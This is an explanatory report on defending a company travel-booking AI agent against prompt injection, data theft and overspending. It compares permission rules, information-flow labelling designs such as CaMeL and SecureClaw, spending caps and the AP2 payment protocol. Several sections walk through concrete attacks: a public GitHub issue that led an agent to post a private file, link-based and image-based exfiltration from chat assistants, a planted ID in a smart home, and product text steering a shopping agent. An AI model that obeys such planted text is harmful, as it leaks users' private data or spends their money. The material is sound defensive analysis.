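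Choosing among finished rules seems easier for models than writing new ones. Meng and colleagues intended website developers to write the rules. The model only had to pick the ones that fit the user's task and fill in details such as a price limit, and the best models did this with over 94% accuracy. The tasks differed from Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. The travel company could use the same approach: a person would write the five rules once, and the employee's form would supply the city, dates and limit for each trip.

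Rules can also be too strict, and the benchmarks on which Progent did well were unlikely to reveal this. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) require this, and they involve more tools and about twice as many steps. Some of the outside text in these tasks contains instructions the agent needs to follow, such as a request to log in before paying. The table shows Progent's results.

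| Agent's model | Tasks completed without Progent | Tasks completed with Progent | Attack success rate without Progent | Attack success rate with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32 of 60 | 4 of 60 | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 11.9% | 0% |

Li and colleagues found that Progent's drafting model assigned permissions poorly when there were many tools. The errors built up over a long task until the rules blocked almost every useful tool. CaMeL, a design that fixes the agent's plan in advance, completed no tasks. A low rate of successful attacks is weaker evidence of safety when an agent seldom finishes its work, because the agent may stop before it reaches the step that the attacker wanted. The models tested were older, and a newer one might draft better rules. Still, a company should measure how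 many ordinary tasks fail because of its rules, as well as how many attacks the rules stop.

An employee whose booking fails will ask for looser rules, and the easiest response is to grant whatever permission the assistant lacked. AWS warns against widening an agent's permissions after an access error without first checking whether the request was legitimate. The Schönefeld booking and the attempt to cancel a colleague's room produce the same kind of error, but only the booking justifies a new rule.

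A system can also learn the limits from an agent's earlier runs. Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, object that Progent depends on someone writing accurate rules for each agent. Their system records where each tool call's arguments came from in earlier, legitimate runs and flags calls that don't fit the pattern. A language model judges the doubtful cases. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, the system blocked 94.3% of the injections that would have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. At that rate, it would interrupt about 100 of the travel company's 2,000 monthly tasks. The company would also lose the main advantage of written rules, which is that anyone can read them and work out what the assistant may do.

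### Agents that click on screens

Every system so far, apart from AC4A's web version, needs a call with a meaningful name and arguments, and agents that click on screens don't produce one. Shi and colleagues exclude such agents from Progent. They suggest future rules could restrict clicks to certain regions of the screen, but a click on the same point can do different things as the page changes.

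Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a browser extension that compares each request with written rules before the browser sends it. It checks requests rather than clicks because any action that changes something on a website ends in a request to the site's server, and requests have stable meanings. On GitLab, a service for programmers, one kind of request always adds a login key to the user's account. A rule could allow a purchase on Amazon only if the total is below $50, however the agent reached the checkout. ceLLMate blocked the attacks in a benchmark for web agents and added 7.25–15% to the response time.

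To apply such a rule, ceLLMate needs a description of which requests are purchases and where the price appears in them. Meng and colleagues want each website to publish this description in a file they call an agent sitemap. They compare it to the files sites already use to guide search engines, but sites would have to write and maintain it. The agent must also act only through the browser, without access to local files, browser settings or developer tools.

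Where a booking service with a programming interface exists, it is a better choice for the travel assistant than hotels' own websites. If the company also lets the assistant book through those websites, and still blocks every request the rules don't allow, someone has to describe each site's requests before the assistant can use it. That might be practical for a few large chains, but hardly for every small hotel.

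## Keeping untrusted text from directing private data

Rules that check each call separately can allow every step of a theft. Suppose a stranger sends an email that appears to come from the Berlin hotel and requests the employee's passport details. The travel assistant reads the email, looks up the passport number in the employee's traveller profile, and replies with it. The company allows all three calls because ordinary bookings need them, but together they let the stranger control where private data goes.

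In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) measured this weakness with AgentLeak, a benchmark in which attackers try to get private data out of teams of agents. With no defence, data leaked in 94% of 496 attacked scenarios. Most leaks went into messages between agents or into shared memory, but in 33% of scenarios the data reached the final answer. Faramesh, which checks each action before it runs, left these rates unchanged, though it blocked every attack on another benchmark, where the attacks aimed at harmful actions. Ma and Schmid supplied Faramesh's rules for these tests, so better rules might have caught some of the leaks.

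### The three-part combination

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gave developers and users a rule of thumb. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

No agent should be able to read private data, take in untrusted text, and send data out all at once. The rule is easy to break by accident, because people add tools one at a time and a single tool can supply two of these abilities. A mailbox holds private messages and anyone can write to it, so an agent that reads mail has all three as soon as it gets an outgoing channel.

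Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's rule. In any one session, an agent may have at most two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. Because the third property includes making changes, the rule also covers an email that gets an agent to delete a booking. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision, such as a person approving its actions. An agent may also switch properties during a session. For example, it could research hotels on the open web, then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens any internal files.

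Meta warns that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. One of its examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details, so Meta restricts what the assistant can send. A person must confirm every reservation or payment, and the assistant may open only web addresses that come from trusted sources. If it could open addresses it had put together itself, it could write private data into one, and whoever runs the site could read that data in the server's log.

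Outgoing channels are easy to overlook. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes two that companies missed in 2026:

- Anthropic's Claude chat app could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and told Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The site learned the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetches.
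- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email without approval only to the user's own inbox. But those emails could contain images stored on an attacker's server, and opening the email sent a request there, with the stolen data in it.

Willison considers the outgoing channel the easiest of the three parts to remove, because an agent without private data or outside text is much less useful. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, takes this approach by limiting outgoing network requests. Planted text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong.

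Training may make the combination less dangerous. After auto mode's clean result in the Trajectory Labs test, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic wrote that the company should have called its post about it "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download test files with a second package, which then steals the data. This looks like ordinary setup work to the agent and to any model reviewing its commands.

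### From a public issue to a private repository

A demonstration on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, shows the three parts working together. GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team describe a chore in ordinary language and have an agent do it whenever a certain event occurs. Levi, in *GitLost*, describes how the security firm Noma got such an agent to publish a private file in 2026:

1. Noma opened an issue, which is a public report or request, in a public repository. It looked like a note from a sales executive and asked what certain files contained. Anyone can open an issue like this without special access.
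2. An automatic rule assigned the issue to someone, which started the workflow. The agent read the issue, then fetched one file from the public repository and another from a private repository in the same organisation.
3. The agent posted the contents of both files as a comment on the issue, where anyone could read them.

Noma ran this test on its own repositories, so no outsider lost data. The agent used only its permissions to read repositories and post comments. According to GitHub, a workflow can read other repositories only if the team gives it a token that grants access to them.

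GitHub had built several safeguards around these agents, which *Under the hood* (2026) described in March. The agent runs in isolation without access to secrets and can't publish anything directly. It submits proposed changes, and ordinary software checks their type and number and removes secrets and other unwanted content. Noma's result is consistent with all of these checks working as designed, because the workflow allowed comments and an ordinary document doesn't look like a password. GitHub still listed rules based on whether data came from a public or a private repository as future work. It also had guardrails against this kind of request, but Levi kept changing the wording until adding one word got the agent to comply.

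Ordinary software can refuse to post private data in a public place. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that code can't fix the flaw, which may be true of the model's tendency to follow instructions. GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes labels that record which repository a piece of data came from. GitHub's documented settings can also hide text written by people the repository hasn't approved, and do so by default in public repositories.

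The defaults are looser for private data. An agent may read every repository its token covers unless the team lists specific ones. GitHub's gateway documentation pairs that default with an output that accepts data under any label. A team that keeps the default therefore depends on the filter for incoming text, which won't stop an attack like Noma's if an automatic rule marks new issues as approved.

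The simplest remedy is to give the agent a token with narrower access. Noma's recommendations, listed in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), include giving agents only the access they need and limiting what they can disclose in public. An agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read private code. Microsoft (2026) has found real injection attempts in public repositories, some in comments that a browser doesn't display but a model reads.

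### CaMeL: planning before reading

Some agents do need all three parts. Google DeepMind's CaMeL divides the work between two models so that neither has the whole combination. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. The privileged model receives the user's request and nothing from outsiders. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls and how data passes between them.
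2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the calls.
3. When the program needs something from an email or web page, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools. It returns a piece of data, such as a date or an address, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the privileged model.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people or services that may read it.
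5. Before each call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose an employee says, "Tell the hotel in my latest confirmation that I'll arrive at 11 pm." The privileged model might write this program, shown here in simplified form:

```
email   = read_latest_confirmation()
address = ask_quarantined_model("What is the hotel's address?", email)
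send_mail(to=address, text="I will arrive at 11 pm.")
```

Instructions planted in the email to forward the whole inbox have no effect, because the program has no such step and the model that reads the email can't add one.

Labels follow the data when the program combines it. If z combines x and y, then

sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A policy can then allow a message only if its recipient may read everything in it. Suppose the employee, the manager and the hotel may read an itinerary, but only the employee and the hotel may read a passport number. A message containing both can't go to the manager.

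CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add a tool call to the program, regardless of how well either model resists attacks. The guarantee depends on the request being trustworthy, so an employee can defeat it by pasting in a fraudster's text. CaMeL also can't verify that the hotel's email is truthful.

Planted text can still change the values that the program uses. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in a simulated smart home. The owner asked the agent to let their daughter in, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access, but planted text in the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's, so the agent let the attacker in.

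Labels can prevent this if a policy requires IDs to come from a trusted source. But the daughter's real ID also came from a message, so that policy would have blocked the owner's legitimate request. Someone has to decide which messages to trust, or ask the owner to confirm the ID.

Planning in advance also makes CaMeL inflexible, which probably explains why it completed none of the AgentDyn tasks. CaMeL checks each call against its policies only as the program runs, so a long task may not fail until its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before it starts and has the model repair a plan that breaks a rule.

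### FIDES and SEAgent

Other systems use labels but let the model choose each step after seeing the result of the last one. In the general method Microsoft describes, every piece of data carries one label for whether it is trustworthy and another for who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in a system called FIDES. FIDES can store untrusted results in variables that the model passes along without reading. If the model does read one, FIDES treats the model's later decisions as untrusted, and a policy can block the model from sending mail or making payments. FIDES is more flexible than CaMeL, but an agent that reads untrusted text may lose the tools it needs to finish its task.

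SEAgent, built by Ji and colleagues, labels tools instead of individual values. It records each tool call as a step in a path and checks the path against written rules. One rule blocks email if the agent has already used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. Another blocks important changes after the agent has read unfiltered text from outside.

On AgentDojo, SEAgent reduced the attack success rate from 39.14% to 0%. Ji and colleagues used a different benchmark to measure its effect on ordinary work. There it wrongly stopped two tasks, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, although anyone can edit it. The travel assistant would run into such mistaken stops constantly, since it reads a hotel's own text before nearly every booking. SEAgent also allows any path that no rule matches, so a company has to anticipate every dangerous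 path.

### SecureClaw's comparison

Ma and Schmid's own system, SecureClaw, keeps most private data away from the model. When an agent requests an invoice, a gateway stores the document and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. If the agent proposes to send the invoice, a policy engine checks the complete request, including the recipient. A separate program, the only one that can send anything, confirms that the request hasn't changed since approval and replaces the reference number with the document.

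Ma and Schmid compared SecureClaw with CaMeL and with Progent's task-specific rules, using AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

| System | Attacks that succeeded, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 | Tasks completed during attacks, of 629 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 198 | 68 | 297 |
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 | 195 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 | 337 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 | 356 |

No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. SecureClaw completed as many tasks as Progent and let through a sixth as many attacks. Four attacks succeeded against SecureClaw, which is too few to rank it below CaMeL on security. If the two were equally secure, all four would still fall on the same system about one time in eight. In three of SecureClaw's four failures, the policy allowed the type of action but didn't restrict it to the right person or context.

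CaMeL's low task score should be read with caution. Ma and Schmid ran the published versions of CaMeL and Progent through adapters, which can introduce faults. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), CaMeL's designers, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, while an undefended agent completed 84%. That is a loss of about one task in 12, compared with more than half in Ma and Schmid's test.

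The choice of model may explain much of the difference. CaMeL's privileged model has to write a working program before it sees any data, which is hard for a weak model. Ma and Schmid used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for their main runs but don't name the model they used for CaMeL. A company considering CaMeL should test it on its own tasks with a current model.

SecureClaw's score also depends on how the benchmark counts success. Trusted software replaces the reference numbers with real values in later calls and before scoring. In separate runs, SecureClaw completed 55 ordinary tasks with this replacement and 45 without it.

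On AgentLeak, SecureClaw reduced the number of scenarios with a leak from 466 to 16, and 15 of those 16 leaks were in the agent's final answer. This protection works only for data that the gateway recognises as private. Ma and Schmid tested a detector that found 99.2% of the sensitive fields, but because most tasks contain many such fields, it missed at least one field in 117 of 996 tasks. When in doubt, the company should mark a field as private, because marking up to 20% of harmless fields by mistake had very little effect on SecureClaw's performance.

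### The hotel email that asks for a passport

The travel company can apply this method to the passport email. Suppose the assistant can send guest details and messages to hotels through the booking service. The company first decides who may read each value and whether the value may determine where data goes:

| Value | Source | Who may read it | May it choose a recipient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport number | Traveller profile | The employee, and the booked hotel through the booking service | No |
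| Hotel on the approved booking | Booking record | The employee and the booking service | Yes |
| Text of the hotel's email | Outsider | The employee | No |
| Reply address in that email | Outsider | The employee | **No** |

The employee asks, "Does my Berlin hotel need anything before I arrive?" A fraudster has sent an email in the hotel's name that tells guests to send their passport number to a certain address. With a design like CaMeL's, the assistant handles it like this:

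1. The privileged model sees only the employee's question. Its program reads the hotel's emails, asks the quarantined model what the hotel needs, and shows the employee the answer. It never looks up a passport.
2. The quarantined model reads the fraudster's email and may believe it. At worst, it returns a false answer, because it has no tools and hasn't seen the passport number.
3. The application shows the answer as plain text, with a note that it comes from an email. It leaves out links and images, which could carry data to the fraudster.
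4. If the employee replies, "Send them my passport details," the privileged model writes a new program. The policy blocks the program if it would send the number to the address in the email, but allows it to enter the number in the booking service's guest form.

For the month when a fraudster's text reached half of all tasks, the earlier estimate was up to 42 successful injections. With this design, each of those could still give an employee a false answer, but none could make the assistant send a passport number to the fraudster's address, as long as the labels and the policy are correct.

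The labels have to cover every copy of the number. Old booking confirmations may contain it, so the company should treat the whole travel mailbox as both private and untrusted. The same rule applies to search terms, web addresses and the "special requests" box on a booking form, since text in any of these leaves the company.

Some honest requests will fail. A small guesthouse might take bookings through the service but collect passport details only by email, and the policy would block that request as it would the fraudster's. The employee can phone the guesthouse on a number from the booking record and then send the details personally. No limit on the assistant will prevent an employee who believes the fraudster from sending the details personally too.

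## Limiting what the agent can book and spend

The plan for the travel assistant replaces the company card with a payment credential that covers only the approved purchase. Several kinds of credential could do this, and they differ in what they limit and who enforces the limit.

### Four ways to give an agent money

| Credential | What it can pay for | Most that one bad task can lose | What it doesn't prevent |
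|---|---|---|---|
| Stored company card | Anything, from any seller | The card's limit, here $50,000 | Further charges until someone blocks the card |
| Single-use card number | One purchase up to a cap, here $700 | $700 | A payment to a fake hotel |
| Token for one merchant | Purchases from that merchant | Whatever limit comes with the token | The wrong room at the right hotel |
| Signed mandate | Purchases that meet conditions the user signed | The maximum in the mandate | A bad purchase that meets the conditions |

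Payment companies already offer ways to limit an agent's spending. A Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in November 2026 describes two that Stripe, a payments company, uses in its digital wallet. Visa and Mastercard supply "agentic tokens", which hide the card number and come with data on what the customer wants to buy, how much the agent may spend, and whether the agent is trusted. Stripe can also create a one-time virtual card for the exact purchase amount, then charge the customer's real card immediately afterwards.

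One-time cards have practical drawbacks. Merchants told the card networks that they pay higher fees on these cards because virtual cards count as commercial cards, and some said that returns are harder to process. The travel company should find out where the refund for a cancelled room would go before it relies on them. A hotel may also try to charge the card again at check-in, for a city tax or a deposit, and fail.

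As with the limits in the policy check, the cap should come from the employee's form and not from the model.

### A cap for each task and a total for each day

Replacing the $50,000 card with a $700 single-use number reduces the maximum loss from one bad task by almost 99%. In the earlier example, one harmful attempt succeeded each month. If each success uses up the whole limit, the expected loss falls from $50,000 a month to $700, with no change to the model.

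But a cap on each purchase doesn't limit the number of purchases. Suppose a faulty update makes the assistant send every booking to a fake travel agency. Across 2,000 tasks, the $700 caps would still allow a loss of $1.4 million. The company therefore needs a daily total as well, and the most it can lose is the smaller of two amounts:

largest loss = min(n × c, d × D)

Here, n is the number of faulty tasks, c is the cap per task, d is the number of days before someone stops the fault, and D is the daily total.

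Normal spending is $1.2 million a month, which averages about $54,500 a day if employees book only on the month's 22 working days. A daily limit just above $40,000, the average over all calendar days, would then block ordinary trips. Suppose the company sets the daily limit D at $80,000. If the fault runs through all 2,000 tasks in one afternoon, the company loses $80,000 instead of $1.4 million.

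The daily total is much less useful against a slow fault. At the usual pace of about 91 tasks per working day, the faulty assistant could spend at most $63,700 a day, below the $80,000 total. After a month, the company could still have lost the full $1.4 million. To catch this, someone has to compare each day's bookings and payees with what employees requested. It would also help to limit payments to each seller the company hasn't used before to $5,000 a day. The fake agency would then get only seven bookings, or $4,900, on the first day.

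Software outside the model should keep these counts and reserve the money before each purchase. Otherwise, if 20 tasks check the remaining balance at the same moment and then spend, all 20 may pass the check even though the balance covers only one purchase.

Totals also miss harm that doesn't appear as spending. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, points out that ten permitted purchases can together make a company dependent on one supplier or create overlapping contracts. The travel assistant could stay within every cap and still book most of the company's hotel stays with one chain.

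### From searching to a final purchase

The company can also limit how far the assistant takes a booking.

| Level | What the assistant can do | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | Find rooms and prices | Some of the employee's time |
| Hold | Reserve a room briefly without paying | Usually nothing, though nobody else can book the room |
| Refundable booking | Pay, with a right to cancel | Nothing if someone cancels before the deadline, otherwise the full price |
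| Final purchase | Pay with no refund | The full price |

The gateway can enforce these levels by giving the assistant only the tools and scopes for the level it needs. Not every seller offers holds. Where holds are free, the company should limit how many the assistant can have at once, because a fault could otherwise put dozens of rooms on hold.

Refundable rates usually cost more. Let m be the extra cost as a share of the ordinary price, and c the chance that the company cancels in time. The refundable rate is cheaper on average when

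(1 − c)(1 + m) < 1

A 10% surcharge for refundable rooms is worth paying if the company cancels more than about 9% of its bookings. The assistant's own errors would hardly justify it, since the earlier estimate was one harmful attempt in 1,000 tasks, and the surcharge would cost $120,000 a month if applied to every trip. But business travellers often change their plans. The company might let the assistant book refundable rooms for trips several weeks away, when plans may change and there is time to notice a mistake, and cheaper non-refundable rooms for the next night.

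### The Agent Payments Protocol

With a single-use card number, the card issuer checks the amount but doesn't know what the employee wanted to buy. A mandate is a signed record of what a user allowed an agent to buy, and on what conditions. The best-documented system that uses mandates is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. Version 0.2, which *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) dates to April 2026, added purchases that an agent makes while the user is away.

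AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification, defines five roles. One company may fill several of them.

- The **shopping agent** finds products, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The **merchant** supplies the cart, sets the price and completes the order.
- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, releases a payment token.
- The **merchant's payment processor** checks that the token is for this cart and processes the payment.
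- The **trusted surface** is the screen on which the user reads and approves a mandate. It must not use a language model.

Each purchase needs a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers what it may pay. Both come in an open form, which sets conditions before anyone knows the exact purchase, and a closed form, which authorises one particular cart.

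| | Open form | Closed form | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | Permitted merchants and items | One cart, signed by the merchant | The merchant |
| Payment mandate | Permitted amounts, payees and cards, and any running budget | One amount to one payee for that cart | The credential provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network |

If the employee is present, only the closed forms are necessary. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps, which would look like this for the hotel in Berlin:

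1. The assistant chooses a room for $540, and the hotel signs a cart with the room and price.
2. The assistant drafts both closed mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The employee reads them there and approves with, for example, a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both mandates with the employee's key. In another version, it uses the key of the company that provides the agent, so the merchant has to trust that company's word that the employee agreed.
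4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a token.
5. The hotel compares the checkout mandate with the cart it signed and requests payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart. The processor and the hotel then return signed receipts.

The two closed mandates share a fingerprint of the cart:

checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(signed cart)

H is a hash function, which turns the cart into a short code that changes if anyone alters the cart. A payment mandate for the $540 room therefore can't be used to pay for a $900 suite.

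### Buying while the user is away

Suppose the employee wants the assistant to watch prices and book a Berlin room once one costs less than $600. The steps change as follows:

1. The assistant drafts open mandates with the conditions, such as a list of approved hotels and a maximum of $600.
2. The employee approves them on the trusted surface, which signs them. The open mandates contain the assistant's public key, so another agent can't use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows.
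3. The employee leaves. Days later, the assistant finds a room and the hotel signs a cart.
4. The assistant fills in the closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider and the hotel check the assistant's signature, the signature on the open mandates, and whether the purchase meets every condition. If a condition can't be resolved, either of them can bring the employee back to approve the purchase.

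This puts the checks outside the model, with parties that can refuse the purchase. All verification must run in ordinary code, even if the merchant uses an AI agent to talk to customers.

The conditions are still fairly crude. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines limits on amounts, merchants, items, cards and the date of payment, but has no ready-made condition for the dates of a stay, the distance from a station or the right to a refund. Developers can define new conditions, or the employee can approve particular rooms by their item numbers. Without either step, an open mandate for "a refundable room near the station for under $600" would enforce only the price and the list of hotels.

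AP2 also has a running budget for repeated purchases. The agent's total spending under a mandate, including the new purchase, must not exceed the maximum. The travel company still needs its cap on the daily total, because 2,000 separate mandates for $700 each would allow $1.4 million.

One rule works only if the agent follows it. To stop the agent from approving several carts with the same permission, the specification forbids it from presenting another open mandate until it has a rejection receipt for the last one. But AP2's designers assume that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection and that any agent may be an attacker. A misled agent might present one $600 mandate to three hotels at once. The credential provider receives all three payment requests, so it could refuse the second and third.

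Google has since handed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's technology chief, says Mastercard also contributed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving to banks, card networks and merchants what a user approved. The alliance's working groups are now developing the two into standards.

AP2 is hardly in use yet. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test in 2026, so they built their own. Agents also still make few purchases on consumer cards, according to Mint. China is further ahead with a different system. Thoughtworks cites reports that Alipay's AI Pay handled 120 million transactions in a week. For now, the travel company is more likely to find a bank that issues single-use card numbers than a hotel that accepts mandates.

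### Valid signatures on the wrong purchase

AP2's signatures stop anyone from changing a purchase after the user approves it, but they don't protect the agent's choice of product before then. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, built a shopping agent on the earlier version of AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. They hid instructions in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first. The agent did so in all 10 trials with the planted text and in none of the 10 without it. The mandates remained valid throughout, even though in six of the trials with planted text the ranking clearly contradicted what the user had asked for, such as a preferred brand.

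Ten successes in ten trials give 95% confidence that the true rate for this set-up is above 74%. But the study used a single request and an older, small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and current models resist planted text much better. It also measured which product came first, not which one people bought. A user who is present sees the cart before signing and can reject it. If the user is away, the attacker's shoes only have to meet the conditions in the open mandate.

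Aviv and colleagues showed how an attacker can widen the conditions themselves. In their demonstration on version 0.2, a user asks for one camera at no more than $50:

1. The shopping agent has a helper agent that compares each proposed mandate with the user's request and raises an alarm if they differ. A change to the helper's prompt now lets it accept differences that seem justified.
2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of authorisation, and that the payee will be settled at checkout.
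3. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The agent's software copies this into the open payment mandate, which now has an $80 maximum and no limit on who gets paid.
4. The helper accepts the explanation. The trusted surface describes the higher maximum as headroom for checkout, and the user approves it.
5. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera.

Every signature is valid, but the user still pays 60% more than the stated limit. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work, because it relied on a weakened prompt and an inattentive user.

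The recommended fixes move the decision from the model to ordinary software, which should compare the maximum with the user's own limit (for the travel company, the $600 on the employee's form) and reject anything higher. A merchant's text may be used as a source for the price, but never as a reason to raise the allowance. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum and a plain notice when the mandate doesn't restrict the payee.

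In another of their demonstrations, a shopping agent, merchants and a credential provider share one set of tools. A dishonest merchant registers a tool with almost the same name as the official pricing tool, and some price requests reach it by mistake. From these requests, the merchant learns the identifiers of live transactions and uses them to call the credential provider's tools. The tools respond because the call arrives through a legitimate merchant's connection, which makes the credential provider a confused deputy. The attack works without misleading a model about a product. AP2 authenticates mandates but not the tool calls around them, so whoever runs the tools has to check who is calling and in what role.

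None of these fixes makes the agent choose well among permitted options. The AgentDojo attacks that steer an agent to a different, legitimate hotel exploit the same weakness. The travel company can reduce this risk by having ordinary software draw up the shortlist from prices, distances and approved suppliers. A hotel's description can then influence only which of the good options the agent chooses.

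### Card networks, banks and merchants can refuse

The company can't decide alone what its agent may buy. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and keep records of each transaction. Following these rules probably protects a company from Visa's fines, but customers can still sue it if the agent exceeds its authority.

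Banks disagree about how much to let agents do. Mint reports that agents can use cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup if the customer enables it. JPMorgan Chase, the largest American credit card issuer by purchase volume, has been blocking agents that customers give their card details to, and has been slow to adopt the agentic tokens. All four banks have recently moved to keep agents out of customers' deposit accounts.

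The banks have some reason for caution. Some payment executives say, without giving figures, that agents' purchases already lead to more returns and more fraud than people's own purchases. In one type of fraud, an agent buys from a fake shop that never delivers. A federal bank regulator's new framework for examiners puts autonomous payment agents in its highest risk tier. But a ban is hard to enforce, and executives at other large banks say it is difficult or impossible to spot agents and shut them off.

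Sellers can also refuse agents. United Airlines announced in November that it would stop personal AI assistants from booking tickets through its systems, so even a travel assistant with a valid payment credential couldn't book there unless United accepted it. Walmart says it will let customers authorise agents and will distinguish the agents' purchases from the customers' own.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

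The main American court case on this question concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon sued in November 2025, and a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

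The ruling depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the federal hacking law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the user does, not Perplexity (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. The judges treated the assistant as a tool and found that this exchange did not, by itself, amount to entering Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason, but Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service.

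On 10 September, the appeals court rejected another request from Amazon (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court about how its system works. On 1 December, a judge dismissed parts of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

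Amazon also blocks agents directly. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon shut out Muse, Meta's AI assistant, in September. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon also has a commercial interest. CNA's *Amazon rolls out text-based shopping through Alexa* reports that Amazon's own assistant, Alexa for Shopping, completes purchases for customers too.

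The travel company shouldn't rely on the August ruling. It concerned a temporary order and an agent in a browser on the user's own machine, while the travel assistant runs on a company server and may itself send requests to hotels' sites. The ruling also doesn't require any site to allow agents. Booking through a service that has agreed to accept the assistant is safer than using a website whose terms forbid it.

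### Who bears the loss

If an agent buys the wrong thing in the United States, the method of payment largely determines who pays for the mistake. The Mondaq briefing describes three sets of rules:

| Payment | Rules | What happens if the agent exceeds its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from a consumer's account | Regulation E | The law presumes the consumer authorised it, if the consumer gave the agent the login or card details |
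| Consumer's credit card | Regulation Z | The charge stands if the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, but the consumer can dispute goods not accepted or not delivered as agreed |
| Company's payment order, or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure in good faith |

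A consumer who gives an agent access to a bank account will therefore usually bear the loss, unless they had told the bank they were withdrawing the agent's access or the bank broke its own security procedures. Some banks plan to tell customers that letting an agent use a card is like lending it to a friend. Credit cards leave more room for disputes, and when the customer wins one, the merchant usually bears the loss. Large merchants can pass that risk to the agent's provider by contract, but a small guesthouse probably can't.

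The consumer rules do little to protect the travel company. Under Article 4A, a bank transfer can bind the company even if nobody there authorised it, which is one more reason not to give the assistant access to the finance login. For card payments, the company's protection depends largely on its contract with the card issuer and on the network's rules, so it should ask the issuer how it treats purchases by agents before the first dispute.

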